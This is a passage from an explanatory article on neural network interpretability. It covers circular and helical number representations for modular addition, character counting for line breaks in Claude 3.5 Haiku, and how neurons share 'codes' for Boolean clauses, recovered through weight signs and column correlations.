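| 225° | 0.48 | (0, 1) |
| 270° | 0.25 | (−1, 0) |

Multiplying each direction by its activation and adding the results gives (0.18, 0.35), a point at about 63°. The nearest number on the clock is two, at 60°, so the answer is right.

More neurons make the doubling more accurate. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, which added modulo 59, the neurons' output angles were almost exactly twice their input angles. At the frequency they examined most closely, the phases were roughly evenly spaced, about three degrees apart. The sum over neurons then approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying the area of one rectangle under a curve. The exact integral is

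∫ ReLU(cos(θ − φ)) cos(γ − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2θ − γ),

taken over a full turn of φ. Since 2θ is the sum of the two input angles, the right-hand side is the clock's readout score multiplied by 2/3. Yip and colleagues found that the account also held for another 150 networks. They used it to prove limits on the MLP's error from its weights, without running every input, which is a stricter test than finding a good fit.

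The method fails when the two inputs are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre, which has no angle to double. The networks compensate with extra circles at twice each main frequency.

Networks that represent their inputs with the same circles can add in different ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that, in earlier work, changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for modular addition. Finding a circle shows how a network represents its inputs and narrows down the possible calculations, but it doesn't establish which one the network performs.

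Researchers can also miss a circle by putting the numbers in the wrong order. Networks that learn modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 5 = 3⁵ and 6 = 3³. Their product is 3⁸, which equals 3², or 2, because powers of 3 repeat every six steps. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents on a six-hour clock. In this order, the representation used only a few frequencies, and the neurons grouped cleanly by frequency.

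### Features with more than one dimension

A number represented as a point on a circle doesn't fit the simple picture of a feature as one direction multiplied by a value, because the point for three is not three times the point for one. One can keep that picture by treating the cosine and sine as two separate features, or instead treat the position on the circle as a single two-dimensional feature. Researchers call the curve or surface that such a feature traces a feature manifold.

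Prieto and colleagues take the first option. They call a quantity such as a sine a value-coding feature, meaning a real number that a weighted sum can recover, and contrast it with presence-coding features such as "this token is the word cat". This distinction separates the circles used for addition from the circle of months, which comes from correlations between words. Each pair of numbers appears only once in their modular addition data, so there are no correlations that could produce a circle. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the sines and cosines at the main frequencies in the number representations, and to 3% when they removed those sines and cosines instead.

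A network that learned the relative positions of 1,000 US cities represented each city by its coordinates, and its accuracy fell from 98% to 22% without them. With this geometry, most of the calculation is subtracting one city's coordinates from another's, which is linear, so the neurons only have to choose the compass direction.

### Addition in language models

Similar circles appear in models that learned arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two integers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right.

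Kantamneni and Tegmark described each model's representation of a number with nine quantities. One is the number itself, which gives a straight line. The others are a cosine and a sine for each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The 10-step circle gives the last digit, and the 2-step circle shows whether the number is odd or even. All four circles return to their starting points after 100 steps, so 42 and 142 have the same position on every circle but different positions on the line. A line combined with one circle forms a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and they call the whole arrangement a generalized helix.

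To test whether the models use this shape, the researchers changed the first number in a sum and ran GPT-J on the changed sum. They then replaced the activation vector at the changed number with a reconstruction of the vector for the original number, and measured how much this raised the score of the original answer.

| What they inserted | Rise in the original answer's score |
|---|---|
| The full original vector | 8.34 |
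| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Best nine directions from principal component analysis | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no relevant effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having nine parameters. The helix is less complete for other tasks, and did worse than principal component analysis on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation.

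In GPT-J, a small number of attention heads (separate units within an attention layer), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for a + b, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. The geometry explains what the heads copy and what the MLPs receive and produce, but not how the MLPs get from two helices to the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but could not isolate that calculation. They modeled the inputs to individual neurons as sums of waves in a, b and a + b, and these models preserved about 75% of the performance. The models describe only a neuron's input before its nonlinearity, so the multiplication in those identities remains unexplained, as it was in the 2023 network.

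A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied the individual neurons involved in arithmetic in four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for correct answers. One of these neurons activates on subtraction problems with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it and several other neurons each add a little to the score of the correct answer, 158. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. Their criterion for a match was fairly loose, requiring only 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those that the rule predicted.

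The two accounts are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. A neuron that applies a cut-off to a wave with a period of 10 is active for every tenth answer, and one that applies a cut-off to a slow wave is active over a range of answers. Many of the heuristic neurons could therefore be taking their input from a helix. A neuron that is active only for results between 150 and 180 also needs input that contains information about the result. The list of neurons doesn't explain where that information comes from, but in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix account, earlier MLPs have already computed it.

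### Counting characters

The neurons also have to form a product. Attention can form a product without neurons, and a study of line breaks shows what this makes possible. Much of the text that language models learn from has lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word, although its input is tokens, with no character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, works out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the main example, lines have at most 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model correctly predicts a line break.

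The researchers averaged the activation vectors for every count from 1 to 150. These averages lie on a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. A weighted sum of the activations also predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. By itself, that result would make it look as if the model represents the count along a single direction.

On a curve, the vectors for 150 counts can have similar lengths and still be far enough apart to distinguish. A line would need either very long vectors at one end or very small gaps between neighbours.

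The other advantage concerns comparison. An attention head scores each earlier token by transforming its vector and the current token's vector with weight matrices and taking their dot product. The token for the previous line break carries the line width w, and the current token carries the count i. If both quantities lay on lines, the score would be proportional to i × w. That is 2,100 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, with 8 characters left, and 6,000 for a count of 60 and a width of 100, with 40 left. The score would simply grow with both numbers. Now suppose that both lie on a circle and that each character corresponds to an angle δ. The head can rotate the count forward by a fixed number of characters, e, so that the score becomes

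cos((w − i − e)δ).

This is highest when exactly e characters remain, whatever the line width, as long as the circle is large enough not to wrap round. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the principle is the same.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. Before the head's transformation, the vectors for counts and widths have cosines of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. One of these heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. The model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a weighted sum can subtract one from the other, and a flat boundary separates "fits" from "doesn't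 fit". On real text, this boundary ranked a true line break above another position 91% of the time.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer harmed line-break predictions much more than other predictions. In the "aluminum" example, subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average for another count, only within those six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model predicted a break.

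They also used the mechanism to make a new prediction. Some counting heads attend to "@@" in records of changes to software, where it marks a new starting point. Inserting "@@" into the example, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The more a pair drew attention away from the line break, the more it tended to change the model's prediction.

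The geometry therefore explains the whole comparison, with attention supplying the product. The curve itself needs a nonlinearity, which comes from the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into proportions. Each head in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, but the heads shift their attention away from the line break at different points, so their sum bends. Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out of their analysis of counting because the attention heads affected the count four times as much. They also did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words of more than one token.

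An idealized shape can also match a representation without being essential to the calculation, so an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing a helix fitted to character counts had little effect within the usual range of line widths, and raised the error only as lines became wider. That helix has three dimensions and the subspace of Gurnee and colleagues has six, so the results may be compatible.

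### What a list of signs would miss

Weight signs describe these calculations poorly. Suppose one neuron in the pizza network has a phase of 20° and another has a phase of 70°. Both have positive weights from both coordinates of the midpoint, but the first writes at 40° and the second at 140°, more than three hours apart on the clock.

The signs of a neuron's weights would reveal more across all 59 input numbers than across two coordinates. The weights from those numbers follow a wave, and the places where it changes sign would determine its phase to within about three degrees. But interpreting the signs this way would require already knowing that the numbers lie on a circle.

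Feature channel coding has another difficulty with this network. It proposes that every neuron in a feature's set computes that feature, but none of the neurons in the table computes "the sum is two". For example, the neuron with a phase of 225° is active for every midpoint between 135° and 315°, half of all angles. Each neuron does have the form of a soft AND, ReLU(x + y − b) with b = 0, but x and y are graded and can be negative, and the answer appears only when the outputs of many neurons are added together.

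No one seems to have published an attempt to read any of these calculations from weight signs alone. Adler and colleagues limited their experiments to Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. Nikankin and colleagues came close to a list of neurons, but they used activations to identify what each neuron does. Yip and colleagues used the weights to explain the mechanism neuron by neuron, as the code view requires, but their explanation depends on the exact angles.

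The claim that geometry describes only storage is therefore too strong. It is wrong for line breaks, where the model makes the comparison by rotating a curve. It is partly right for addition, because the circles explain the inputs and the readout but not how neurons combine two numbers, which researchers have so far worked out only in the small networks. Adler and colleagues themselves credit Nanda and colleagues with identifying an exact algorithm, and they accept that soft Boolean logic doesn't account for all neural computation. They speculate that early layers in the brain might translate graded signals into soft Boolean ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku handles line breaks in a similar order. Its early layers hold graded counts, and features near the end become active only when the next word is too long to fit.

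## Features as sets of neurons

Adler and colleagues explain feature channel coding using a layer with hand-chosen weights, then look for the same arrangement in networks trained on logic problems.

### A layer built by hand

One feature of the hand-built layer is "x3 and x6 are both true", and its code is {4, 10}. Both inputs have a weight of 1 into neurons 4 and 10, and both neurons have a bias of −1, so each of them computes

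ReLU(x3 + x6 − 1).

This is 1 when both inputs are true and 0 otherwise. The weight matrix has a row for each neuron and a column for each input. The columns for x3 and x6 are identical, so each of the two neurons can do the whole calculation by itself.

One neuron would be enough to identify a feature if no other feature used it. A second neuron helps tell features apart when they share neurons, as the two features in the earlier three-neuron layer shared neuron B. Larger codes leave more room for error. In that layer, each feature also activated half of the other's code, but if two codes of ten neurons share only one neuron, each feature activates just a tenth of the other's code.

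The hand-built case follows a construction from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), an earlier paper by Adler and Shavit. Another theoretical paper from that year, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, uses a looser arrangement. Each neuron receives a largely random subset of the inputs and checks whether at least two of them are true. Averaging the neurons that receive both x3 and x6 gives a reading of "x3 and x6". This works for every pair of inputs at once, which means 120 pairs for sixteen inputs.

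A network that needs only a few particular pairs of inputs can use its neurons more efficiently. If each input went to a random half of sixteen neurons, two given inputs would share only about four. Two inputs with identical columns share all eight of their neurons. Columns can be identical only if each input belongs to a single feature. If x3 also formed a feature with x9, it would need positive weights into a second set of neurons that x6 did not reach. The code for "x3 and x6" would then be the set of neurons that receive both inputs, as in the looser arrangement.

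### A trained network with sixteen neurons

To see whether training produces such codes, Adler and colleagues generated a formula at random:

(x3 and x11) or (x9 and x13) or (x2 and x6) or (x0 and x4) or (x5 and x12) or (x7 and x15) or (x8 and x10) or (x1 and x14).

The formula has eight clauses, and each of the sixteen variables appears in exactly one. The network had sixteen inputs, a hidden layer of sixteen neurons and one output neuron. It trained for 2,000 passes through 30,000 random inputs, using the Adam optimizer and binary cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes confident wrong answers most heavily.

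Each training input had between two and six true variables, which keeps the inputs sparse and balances true and false outputs more evenly. If every variable were true half the time, each clause would fail with probability 3/4, all eight would fail with probability (3/4)⁸, and the formula would be true on 90% of inputs. If each count from two to six is equally likely, the formula is true on about 40%.

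In their Red Hat article, the researchers show the learned weights as a heat map, in three stages. In its raw form the matrix reveals little, except that neuron 2 plays almost no part. They then reorder the columns so that the two variables of each clause are next to each other, and many neighbouring columns begin to look alike. Finally, they keep only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. In every remaining row, the two weights from each clause are almost the same. There are at least nine such rows and eight clauses, which makes at least 72 matches, far too many for coincidence. (The reordering uses the formula, and recovering a formula without knowing it is a separate problem.)

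The positive weights in these columns give the codes. The article lists three of them.

| Clause | Code |
|---|---|
| x3 and x11 | {0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15} |
| x9 and x13 | {0, 6, 8, 14} |
| x5 and x12 | {6, 8, 9, 10, 15} |

When x3 and x11 are true and everything else is false, all six neurons in the code for "x3 and x11" become active. When x3 and x4 are true instead, no clause is true, and only neurons 0 and 4 of the six become active. Only these two are also in the code for "x0 and x4", so they receive positive weights from both x3 and x4. The other four receive a positive weight from x3 but not from x4, and one input is not enough to overcome their negative bias.

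Neuron 4 belongs to the codes of four clauses: "x3 and x11", "x0 and x4", "x7 and x15" and "x1 and x14". It activates about equally for x3 and x11, which make the formula true, and for x3 and x4, which don't. As in the three-neuron layer, the information is in how many neurons of the code are active.

### Positive and negative witnesses

Counting active neurons works well for x3 and x4, but it fails on other inputs the network had to handle. We can see this if we simplify the three listed codes by setting every positive weight and every outgoing weight to 1 and every bias to −1.

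| True inputs | Formula | Active neurons | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x11 | true | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | 6 |
| x9, x13 | true | 0, 6, 8, 14 | 4 |
| x3, x4 | false | 0, 4 | 2 |
| x3, x5 | false | 6, 10, 15 | 3 |
| x3, x5, x9 | false | 0, 6, 8, 10, 15 | 6 |

The last input contains one variable from each of three clauses. Neuron 6 belongs to all three codes, so it receives 3 and its activation is 2, twice what a true clause would produce. The total is 6, the same as for "x3 and x11" and higher than for "x9 and x13". No cut-off on this sum gives the right answer for all five inputs. The trained weights are not all equal, so the real sums differ from these, but the same kind of interference occurs whenever several true variables feed a shared neuron.

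The network deals with this by using some of its neurons as evidence against a true answer. Adler and colleagues call a hidden neuron a positive witness if its outgoing weight is positive and a negative witness if the weight is negative. The codes above consist entirely of positive witnesses.

Neuron 3 is a negative witness. It has positive weights from x3 and x4 and a positive bias, so it is strongly active when both are true. Because its outgoing weight is negative, it then pushes the output strongly towards "false", outweighing the weaker push towards "true" from neurons 0 and 4. When x3 and x11 are true, neuron 3 is much less active, because its weights from these inputs have opposite signs and partly cancel. The researchers found more generally that the two variables of a clause have matching weights in positive witnesses and tend to have opposite weights in negative witnesses.

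An idealized negative witness, N, can be added to the simplified codes. It has weights of 1 from x3, x4, x5 and x9, weights of −1 from the other variable in each of their clauses, a bias of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of −2.

| True inputs | Sum from positive witnesses | Activation of N | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3, x11 | 6 | 0.5 | 5 |
| x9, x13 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| x3, x4 | 2 | 2.5 | −3 |
| x3, x5 | 3 | 2.5 | −2 |
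| x3, x5, x9 | 6 | 3.5 | −1 |

A cut-off at zero now gives the right answer every time. N roughly counts the true variables whose partners are false and subtracts more when there are more of them, without identifying any clause.

One such neuron isn't enough for the whole formula. If x11, x12 and x13 are the true variables, all their weights into N are negative, so N is inactive and the positive witnesses again add up to 6. Of the 120 pairs of variables, 112 combine variables from different clauses. A negative witness with one positive and one negative weight from every clause responds strongly only to the 28 pairs in which both weights are positive, a quarter of the 112. The network therefore needs several negative witnesses with different patterns of signs, or positive codes that overlap too little to cause errors on the pairs the negative witnesses miss.

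Only the positive witnesses fit the simplest statement of feature channel coding, that the neurons in a feature's code become active when the feature is present and the others don't. Neuron 3, a negative witness, has a positive bias, so it remains slightly active when x3 and x11 are true. An explanation of the network's answer needs both groups of witnesses, and a negative witness such as neuron 3 has no clause of its own.

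### AND, OR and the bias

Both the hand-built neurons and the positive witnesses compute a soft AND, ReLU(x + y − b). The hand-built layer has b = 1, which reproduces logical AND exactly for inputs of 0 and 1. Training can produce other values of b, and the expression becomes an OR as b approaches zero.

| True inputs | b = 1 | b = 0.61 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 0 | 0.39 | 1 |
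| both | 1 | 1.39 | 2 |

With b = 0, the neuron is active when at least one input is true. With b = 0.61, it is active in the same cases, but much more strongly when both are true. The neuron is soft because the next layer has to distinguish a large activation from a small one.

The middle column uses a value from the experiments. Adler and colleagues found that training produced an average bias of −0.61 for AND and 0.0079 for OR. Since the bias is −b, these averages match the theory, which requires a clearly negative bias for AND and almost none for OR.

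Which inputs activate a neuron depends on how its bias compares with its weights. The table assumes weights of 1, so a trained neuron with a bias of −0.61 doesn't necessarily give 0.39 for a single true input. If its weights were 0.6, it would stay inactive for one true input and give 0.59 for two, making it an AND without leakage. The OR average of 0.0079 raises a smaller difficulty for a method based on signs, because it is positive, and reading it as "no threshold" requires deciding how close to zero counts as zero.

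The roles of AND and OR can also be reversed in the formula. An AND of ORs, such as

(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4),

is true when every clause contains at least one true variable. One might expect the hidden neurons to compute the ORs and the output neuron to combine them. When Adler and colleagues trained a network on a formula of this form, it learned an equivalent one instead. By De Morgan's laws, two basic rules of logic, the formula above is the same as

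not [(x1 and x2 are both false) or (x3 and x4 are both false)].

The limits of a ReLU suggest why training might favour this version. A neuron that computes an OR as ReLU(x1 + x2) gives 1 when one input is true and 2 when both are. If a second neuron computes ReLU(x3 + x4), the two outputs add up to 2 when only x1 and x3 are true, which satisfies both clauses. They also add up to 2 when only x1 and x2 are true, which leaves the second clause unsatisfied, so no cut-off on the total can separate the two cases.

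The De Morgan version avoids the problem by counting the clauses that fail. The neuron ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) outputs 1 when x1 and x2 are both false and 0 otherwise, and ReLU(1 − x3 − x4) does the same for the second clause. The formula is true exactly when their sum is zero. The direct version also works but takes two neurons per clause, because an exact OR is ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

This version reverses the signs of the hand-built layer. The inputs have negative weights into their shared neurons, the biases are positive, and the outgoing weights are negative. The neurons still compute a soft AND, but of "x1 is false" and "x2 is false". A researcher looking for neurons that activate when "x1 or x2" is true would find none, even though the formula contains that clause. So even on a logic problem, a network's features can be parts of a different formula from the one the experimenter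 wrote, as long as both formulas give the same answers.

### From codes to angles

Any code can be written as a vector with a 1 for each neuron that belongs to it and a 0 for each neuron that doesn't. The dot product of two such vectors is the number of neurons the codes share, and the squared length of each vector is the size of its code. The cosine of the angle between codes A and B is therefore

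(number of shared neurons) / √(size of A × size of B).

The earlier rule for codes of the same size extends to codes of different sizes. The code of "x3 and x11" has six neurons and that of "x9 and x13" has four. They share neurons 0 and 6, so the cosine between them is 2/√(6 × 4), or about 0.41.

| Clauses | Shared neurons | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| x3 and x11; x9 and x13 | 0, 6 | 0.41 | 66° |
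| x3 and x11; x5 and x12 | 6, 10, 15 | 0.55 | 57° |
| x9 and x13; x5 and x12 | 6, 8 | 0.45 | 63° |

Adler and colleagues use this relationship to connect their hypothesis with the geometric idea of nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine also relates to the computation, because its numerator counts the neurons that two codes share, and these are the neurons that become active by mistake. For example, when x3 and x9 are true, neurons 0 and 6 receive both inputs because they belong to both codes.

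These three angles are some way from 90 degrees. The three codes together contain nine positive witnesses, and the whole network can have at most fourteen, since neuron 3 is a negative witness and neuron 2 is nearly unused. Codes of six and four neurons drawn at random from a set of nine to fourteen would share between 1.7 and 2.7 neurons on average, and the actual codes share two. The other two overlaps are also about what chance would produce. This network is good evidence that the variables of a clause share a code, but its published codes provide no evidence that training kept different codes apart. With so few neurons, training may have had little room to separate them.

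The translation also loses other information. The cosine is the same in both directions, but interference between codes of different sizes is not. The codes of "x3 and x11" and "x9 and x13" have six and four neurons and share two. When "x3 and x11" is true, it activates half of the neurons in the code of "x9 and x13". In the other direction, the fraction is a third. The cosine, 0.41, is the geometric mean of these two fractions. Codes of three and two neurons that share one have the same cosine, but they are more fragile. If training left one neuron too weak, a code of two would lose half its signal, while a code of four would lose only a quarter.

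The cosine also contains no information about the bias. The same two codes could compute ANDs or ORs, with the same angle between them.

The most serious loss is that a vector of 0s and 1s cannot represent negative weights. In Shi and colleagues' example of a rotated layer, the two features have perpendicular directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1). Listing only the neurons involved would give both features the same code, so the cosine between their codes would be 1.

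Using the actual weights instead of 0s and 1s doesn't solve this problem in the sixteen-neuron network, because the two groups of witnesses have opposite patterns. Suppose that x3 and x11 each had a weight of 1 into the six neurons of their code, and weights of 1 and −1 into six negative witnesses. The positive witnesses would add 6 to the dot product of the two columns and the negative witnesses would subtract 6, so the columns would be perpendicular. The two variables would seem unrelated from that angle, although they form a clause. Sorting the neurons by the sign of their outgoing weights reveals the connection, and the angles within each group then reveal it too. The idea of looking at the two groups separately comes from the code view.

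### Why the neurons are shared

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, that a layer has more features than neurons, doesn't apply to this network, which had eight clauses and sixteen hidden neurons. Eight neurons could have computed one clause each as ReLU(x + y − 1), and their sum would have been zero exactly when the formula was false. That solution has no interference and needs no negative witnesses. Even the nine positive witnesses in the three published codes would have been enough. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* notes that a network computing more features than it has neurons must have polysemantic neurons. This network shows that a network computing fewer features than it has neurons can also have them.

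Adler and colleagues suggest that the explanation is the number of local minima, meaning settings of the weights that no small change can improve. If far more minima have shared neurons than separate ones, training from a random start will usually end at one with shared neurons. They neither proved this conjecture nor tested it by counting minima.

A rough count makes it seem likely that clauses will share neurons, but it doesn't show that training produces sharing. With eight clauses, a neuron can belong to any of 2⁸ = 256 combinations of codes. Only nine of these involve no sharing, one for each clause and one for no clause. Across sixteen neurons, the fraction of arrangements without any sharing is (9/256)¹⁶, or about 5 in 10²⁴. But most arrangements don't solve the problem, and those that do may not be equally easy for training to reach. The fraction could be just as small even if training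 reliably found separate neurons.

The researchers compare their conjecture with *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, in which Lecomte and colleagues call this kind of sharing incidental. The paper uses theory and experiments to show that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. The random starting weights assign several features to the same neuron by chance, and training then strengthens the overlap. Either regularization (penalties that keep a network's numbers small) or noise in the neurons can cause this.

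A similar process could easily have started in the sixteen-neuron network. If the initial signs were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, both variables of a given clause would have positive weights into a given neuron with probability 1/4. A neuron would then begin with two of the eight clauses on average, and about 63% of neurons would begin with at least two. The formula also limits the errors from sharing neurons. If two clauses that share a neuron are both true, the extra activation does no harm because the answer is "true" anyway. Sharing causes errors only on inputs that mix variables from different clauses, and the negative witnesses reduce those errors.

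There is also evidence against relying on a count. Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, studied the same type of formula, an OR of ANDs in which each variable appears once. In their experiments, training found compact solutions whose neurons were aligned with the clauses, even though many unaligned networks also had zero training error. They also studied gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps, using the conditions that solutions with the smallest weights must satisfy. They proved that gradient flow cannot converge to zero-error solutions that memorize the training examples, and that the best points satisfying these conditions are exactly the networks aligned with the clauses.

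The two results are compatible because the networks and data were different. Bronstein and colleagues used a convex network, whose output is a convex function of its inputs. The usual way to guarantee this with one layer of ReLUs is to forbid negative outgoing weights, which would also rule out negative witnesses. Without negative witnesses, a network has fewer ways to correct the errors caused by sharing neurons. Bronstein and colleagues also used uniformly distributed inputs, so half the variables were true on average, compared with two to six out of sixteen for Adler and colleagues. With more true variables, shared neurons would become active by mistake more often. Retraining the sixteen-neuron network without negative outgoing weights, and separately on uniform inputs, would show whether either difference is enough to give each clause its own neurons.

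## Reading codes from the weights

Adler and colleagues needed the formula to see the codes in the sixteen-neuron network. A useful method would have to work even when nobody knows the formula and when a layer's inputs are mixtures of features.

### Pairing the variables

Their simplest method recovers a formula of two-variable clauses from the weight matrix alone. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, computes the correlation between every two columns, and pairs the columns that correlate most strongly. Each pair is a proposed clause, and the biases help tell AND from OR.

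The absolute values matter because the two variables of a clause have opposite weights into negative witnesses, which can hide the variables' similarity. The following made-up layer computes two clauses, "x1 and x2" and "x3 and x4".

| Neuron | Outgoing weight | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | positive | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | positive | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| R | negative | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
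| S | negative | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Correlating the column for x1 with the other three gives these values.

| Column | Correlation of weights | Correlation of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | −0.21 | 1 |
| x3 | 0.64 | 0 |
| x4 | −0.09 | 0 |

The raw weights would pair x1 with x3, which is wrong. The absolute values pair it with x2.

Adler and colleagues found that this procedure can recover the whole formula when a network has learned the task well, and that its success tracks test accuracy. This is expected if the network uses the codes to compute, because a network that hasn't learned a clause is unlikely to have matching weights for that clause's two variables. The method is therefore least informative about networks that perform badly, which are often the ones a researcher wants to diagnose.

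The number of neurons also limits it. The correlation between two unrelated columns of 16 random numbers typically differs from zero by about 0.26. The sixteen-variable formula has 112 pairs of variables from different clauses, and the largest of 112 such chance correlations would be around 0.6, so a real pair needs a correlation above that to stand out. With 128 neurons, the largest chance correlation would be only about 0.2, and the same pair would be much easier to find.

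The procedure also assumes that each variable belongs to exactly one clause. If x3 formed one clause with x11 and another with x9, its column would partly resemble both of theirs, and a method that gives each variable a single partner would miss one of them. Unless the researcher first removes columns with negligible weights, a variable that isn't in the formula would still get a partner, because correlation ignores the size of the weights.

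A similar method works for longer clauses. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used clauses of four variables and compared columns by their dot products, without taking absolute values. A typical negative witness has one positive and three negative weights from a clause. Three of the six pairs of these weights have matching signs and three have opposite signs, so the contributions of negative witnesses roughly cancel and those of positive witnesses remain. With two variables per clause, a negative witness has only one pair, and its signs are always opposite, so these contributions don't cancel one another.

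In Kong and colleagues' smallest example, the method fails gradually. An eight-neuron network learned an eight-clause formula to 78.7% accuracy, and only four of the clauses had clear codes. A sixteen-neuron version with the same number of non-zero weights reached 99.4%, with clear codes for all eight clauses. But the researchers had used the formula to decide which weights each neuron in the wider version would keep, so its clear codes are partly a result of the design.

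### Counting sign patterns

Matching columns show which variables belong together. Adler and colleagues test whether the weights have the signs that feature channel coding predicts. For each neuron and each clause of four variables, they record the signs of the four weights, writing 4P for four positive weights, 3N1P for three negative and one positive, and so on. They then count how often each pattern occurs and compare the counts with those in random matrices.

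A layer of 16 neurons with eight clauses has 128 combinations of neuron and clause. If every sign were set by an independent coin toss, the layer would contain these patterns.

| Pattern | Share of random patterns | Expected number out of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 4P | 1/16 | 8 |
| 3P1N | 4/16 | 32 |
| 2P2N | 6/16 | 48 |
| 3N1P | 4/16 | 32 |
| 4N | 1/16 | 8 |

In trained networks, 4P is more common than this among positive witnesses, and 3N1P is more common among negative witnesses. A neuron with the 4P pattern computes a soft AND of the clause, as in the two-variable case. The 3N1P pattern extends the two-variable negative witness, whose weights have opposite signs. With weights of 1 and −1, the neuron's total rises by 1 when only the positive variable is true and falls by 2 when the whole clause is true. The neuron therefore responds to an incomplete clause but not to a complete one.

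A 4P pattern is stronger evidence than a 3N1P pattern because it is four times rarer among random patterns. A quarter of random patterns are 3N1P, so any layer contains many of them, and only a clear excess is meaningful.

A count also needs a rule for weights near zero. Bebchuk and Shavit require each of the four weights to have the right sign and at least a minimum size, and they define the distance from a code as the number of weights that fail this test. The weights (0.8, 0.5, −0.1, 0.9) are at distance 1 from 4P. If we ignore the minimum size, they are at distance 2 from 3N1P, because two of the positive weights would have to be negative to match it. Near misses are even weaker evidence than exact matches, because 11 of the 16 sign patterns are within distance 1 of 3N1P, and 5 are within distance 1 of 4P.

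Adler and colleagues fixed the sorting formula before training, so they had only one order to try and could not have chosen it by looking at the trained weights. When they sorted the columns by a wrong formula, the result looked random. Both facts weaken the objection that anyone who sorts a matrix by a known formula will see the structure they were looking for.

The wrong formula is in some ways a better control than a random matrix. Suppose 60% of the weights into positive witnesses are positive, for reasons unrelated to the clauses. The chance of 4P would then be 0.6⁴, or 13%, about twice the share in the table, and someone comparing the weights with coin tosses would mistake the difference for evidence of codes. Regrouping the columns by a wrong formula doesn't change any neuron's positive and negative weights, so if an excess disappears, it must have come from the grouping.

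The objection applies more strongly to column correlation, which groups columns by the similarity of their weights. Finding matching weights within those groups therefore proves nothing. Testing the method requires checking the recovered clauses against the true formula or the network's answers.

Pattern counting has a different weakness, because it can confirm a formula but can find one only by trying every grouping and keeping the one with the most codes. This search is feasible for sixteen variables in pairs, which can be grouped in about two million ways, but not for thirty-two variables in eight clauses of four, which can be grouped in about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways. Comparing the columns of all thirty-two variables takes only 496 correlations.

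### Codes during training

Counting the patterns after each stage of training shows when they appear. According to Kong and colleagues, the emergence of codes in Adler and colleagues' networks was tightly correlated with improvements in performance. This links the codes to the task more closely than a count at the end of training could, but it is still a correlation between two quantities that both increase during training.

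Bebchuk and Shavit followed individual combinations of neuron and clause and found that training mostly sharpens patterns that are nearly there by chance. In networks with 32 neurons, 59% of the combinations that ended as codes had started within distance 1 of a code, compared with 39% of all combinations. The mixture of patterns could explain some of this gap, because random weights are often close to 3N1P. But when they retrained networks after removing many of the weights, they looked at 4P and 3N1P separately, and the eventual codes started closer in both cases.

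Many promising patterns never became codes. A pattern was more likely to disappear during training when its neuron already had several other near-codes, and sometimes a clause's code moved to a neuron with fewer. In one run, a neuron that would have carried four 4P patterns ended with three, and the fourth appeared on another neuron. Which neurons a code uses therefore depends on chance in training. Retrained networks often recovered the same pattern for the same clause on different neurons, and networks with quite different codes could reach similar accuracy.

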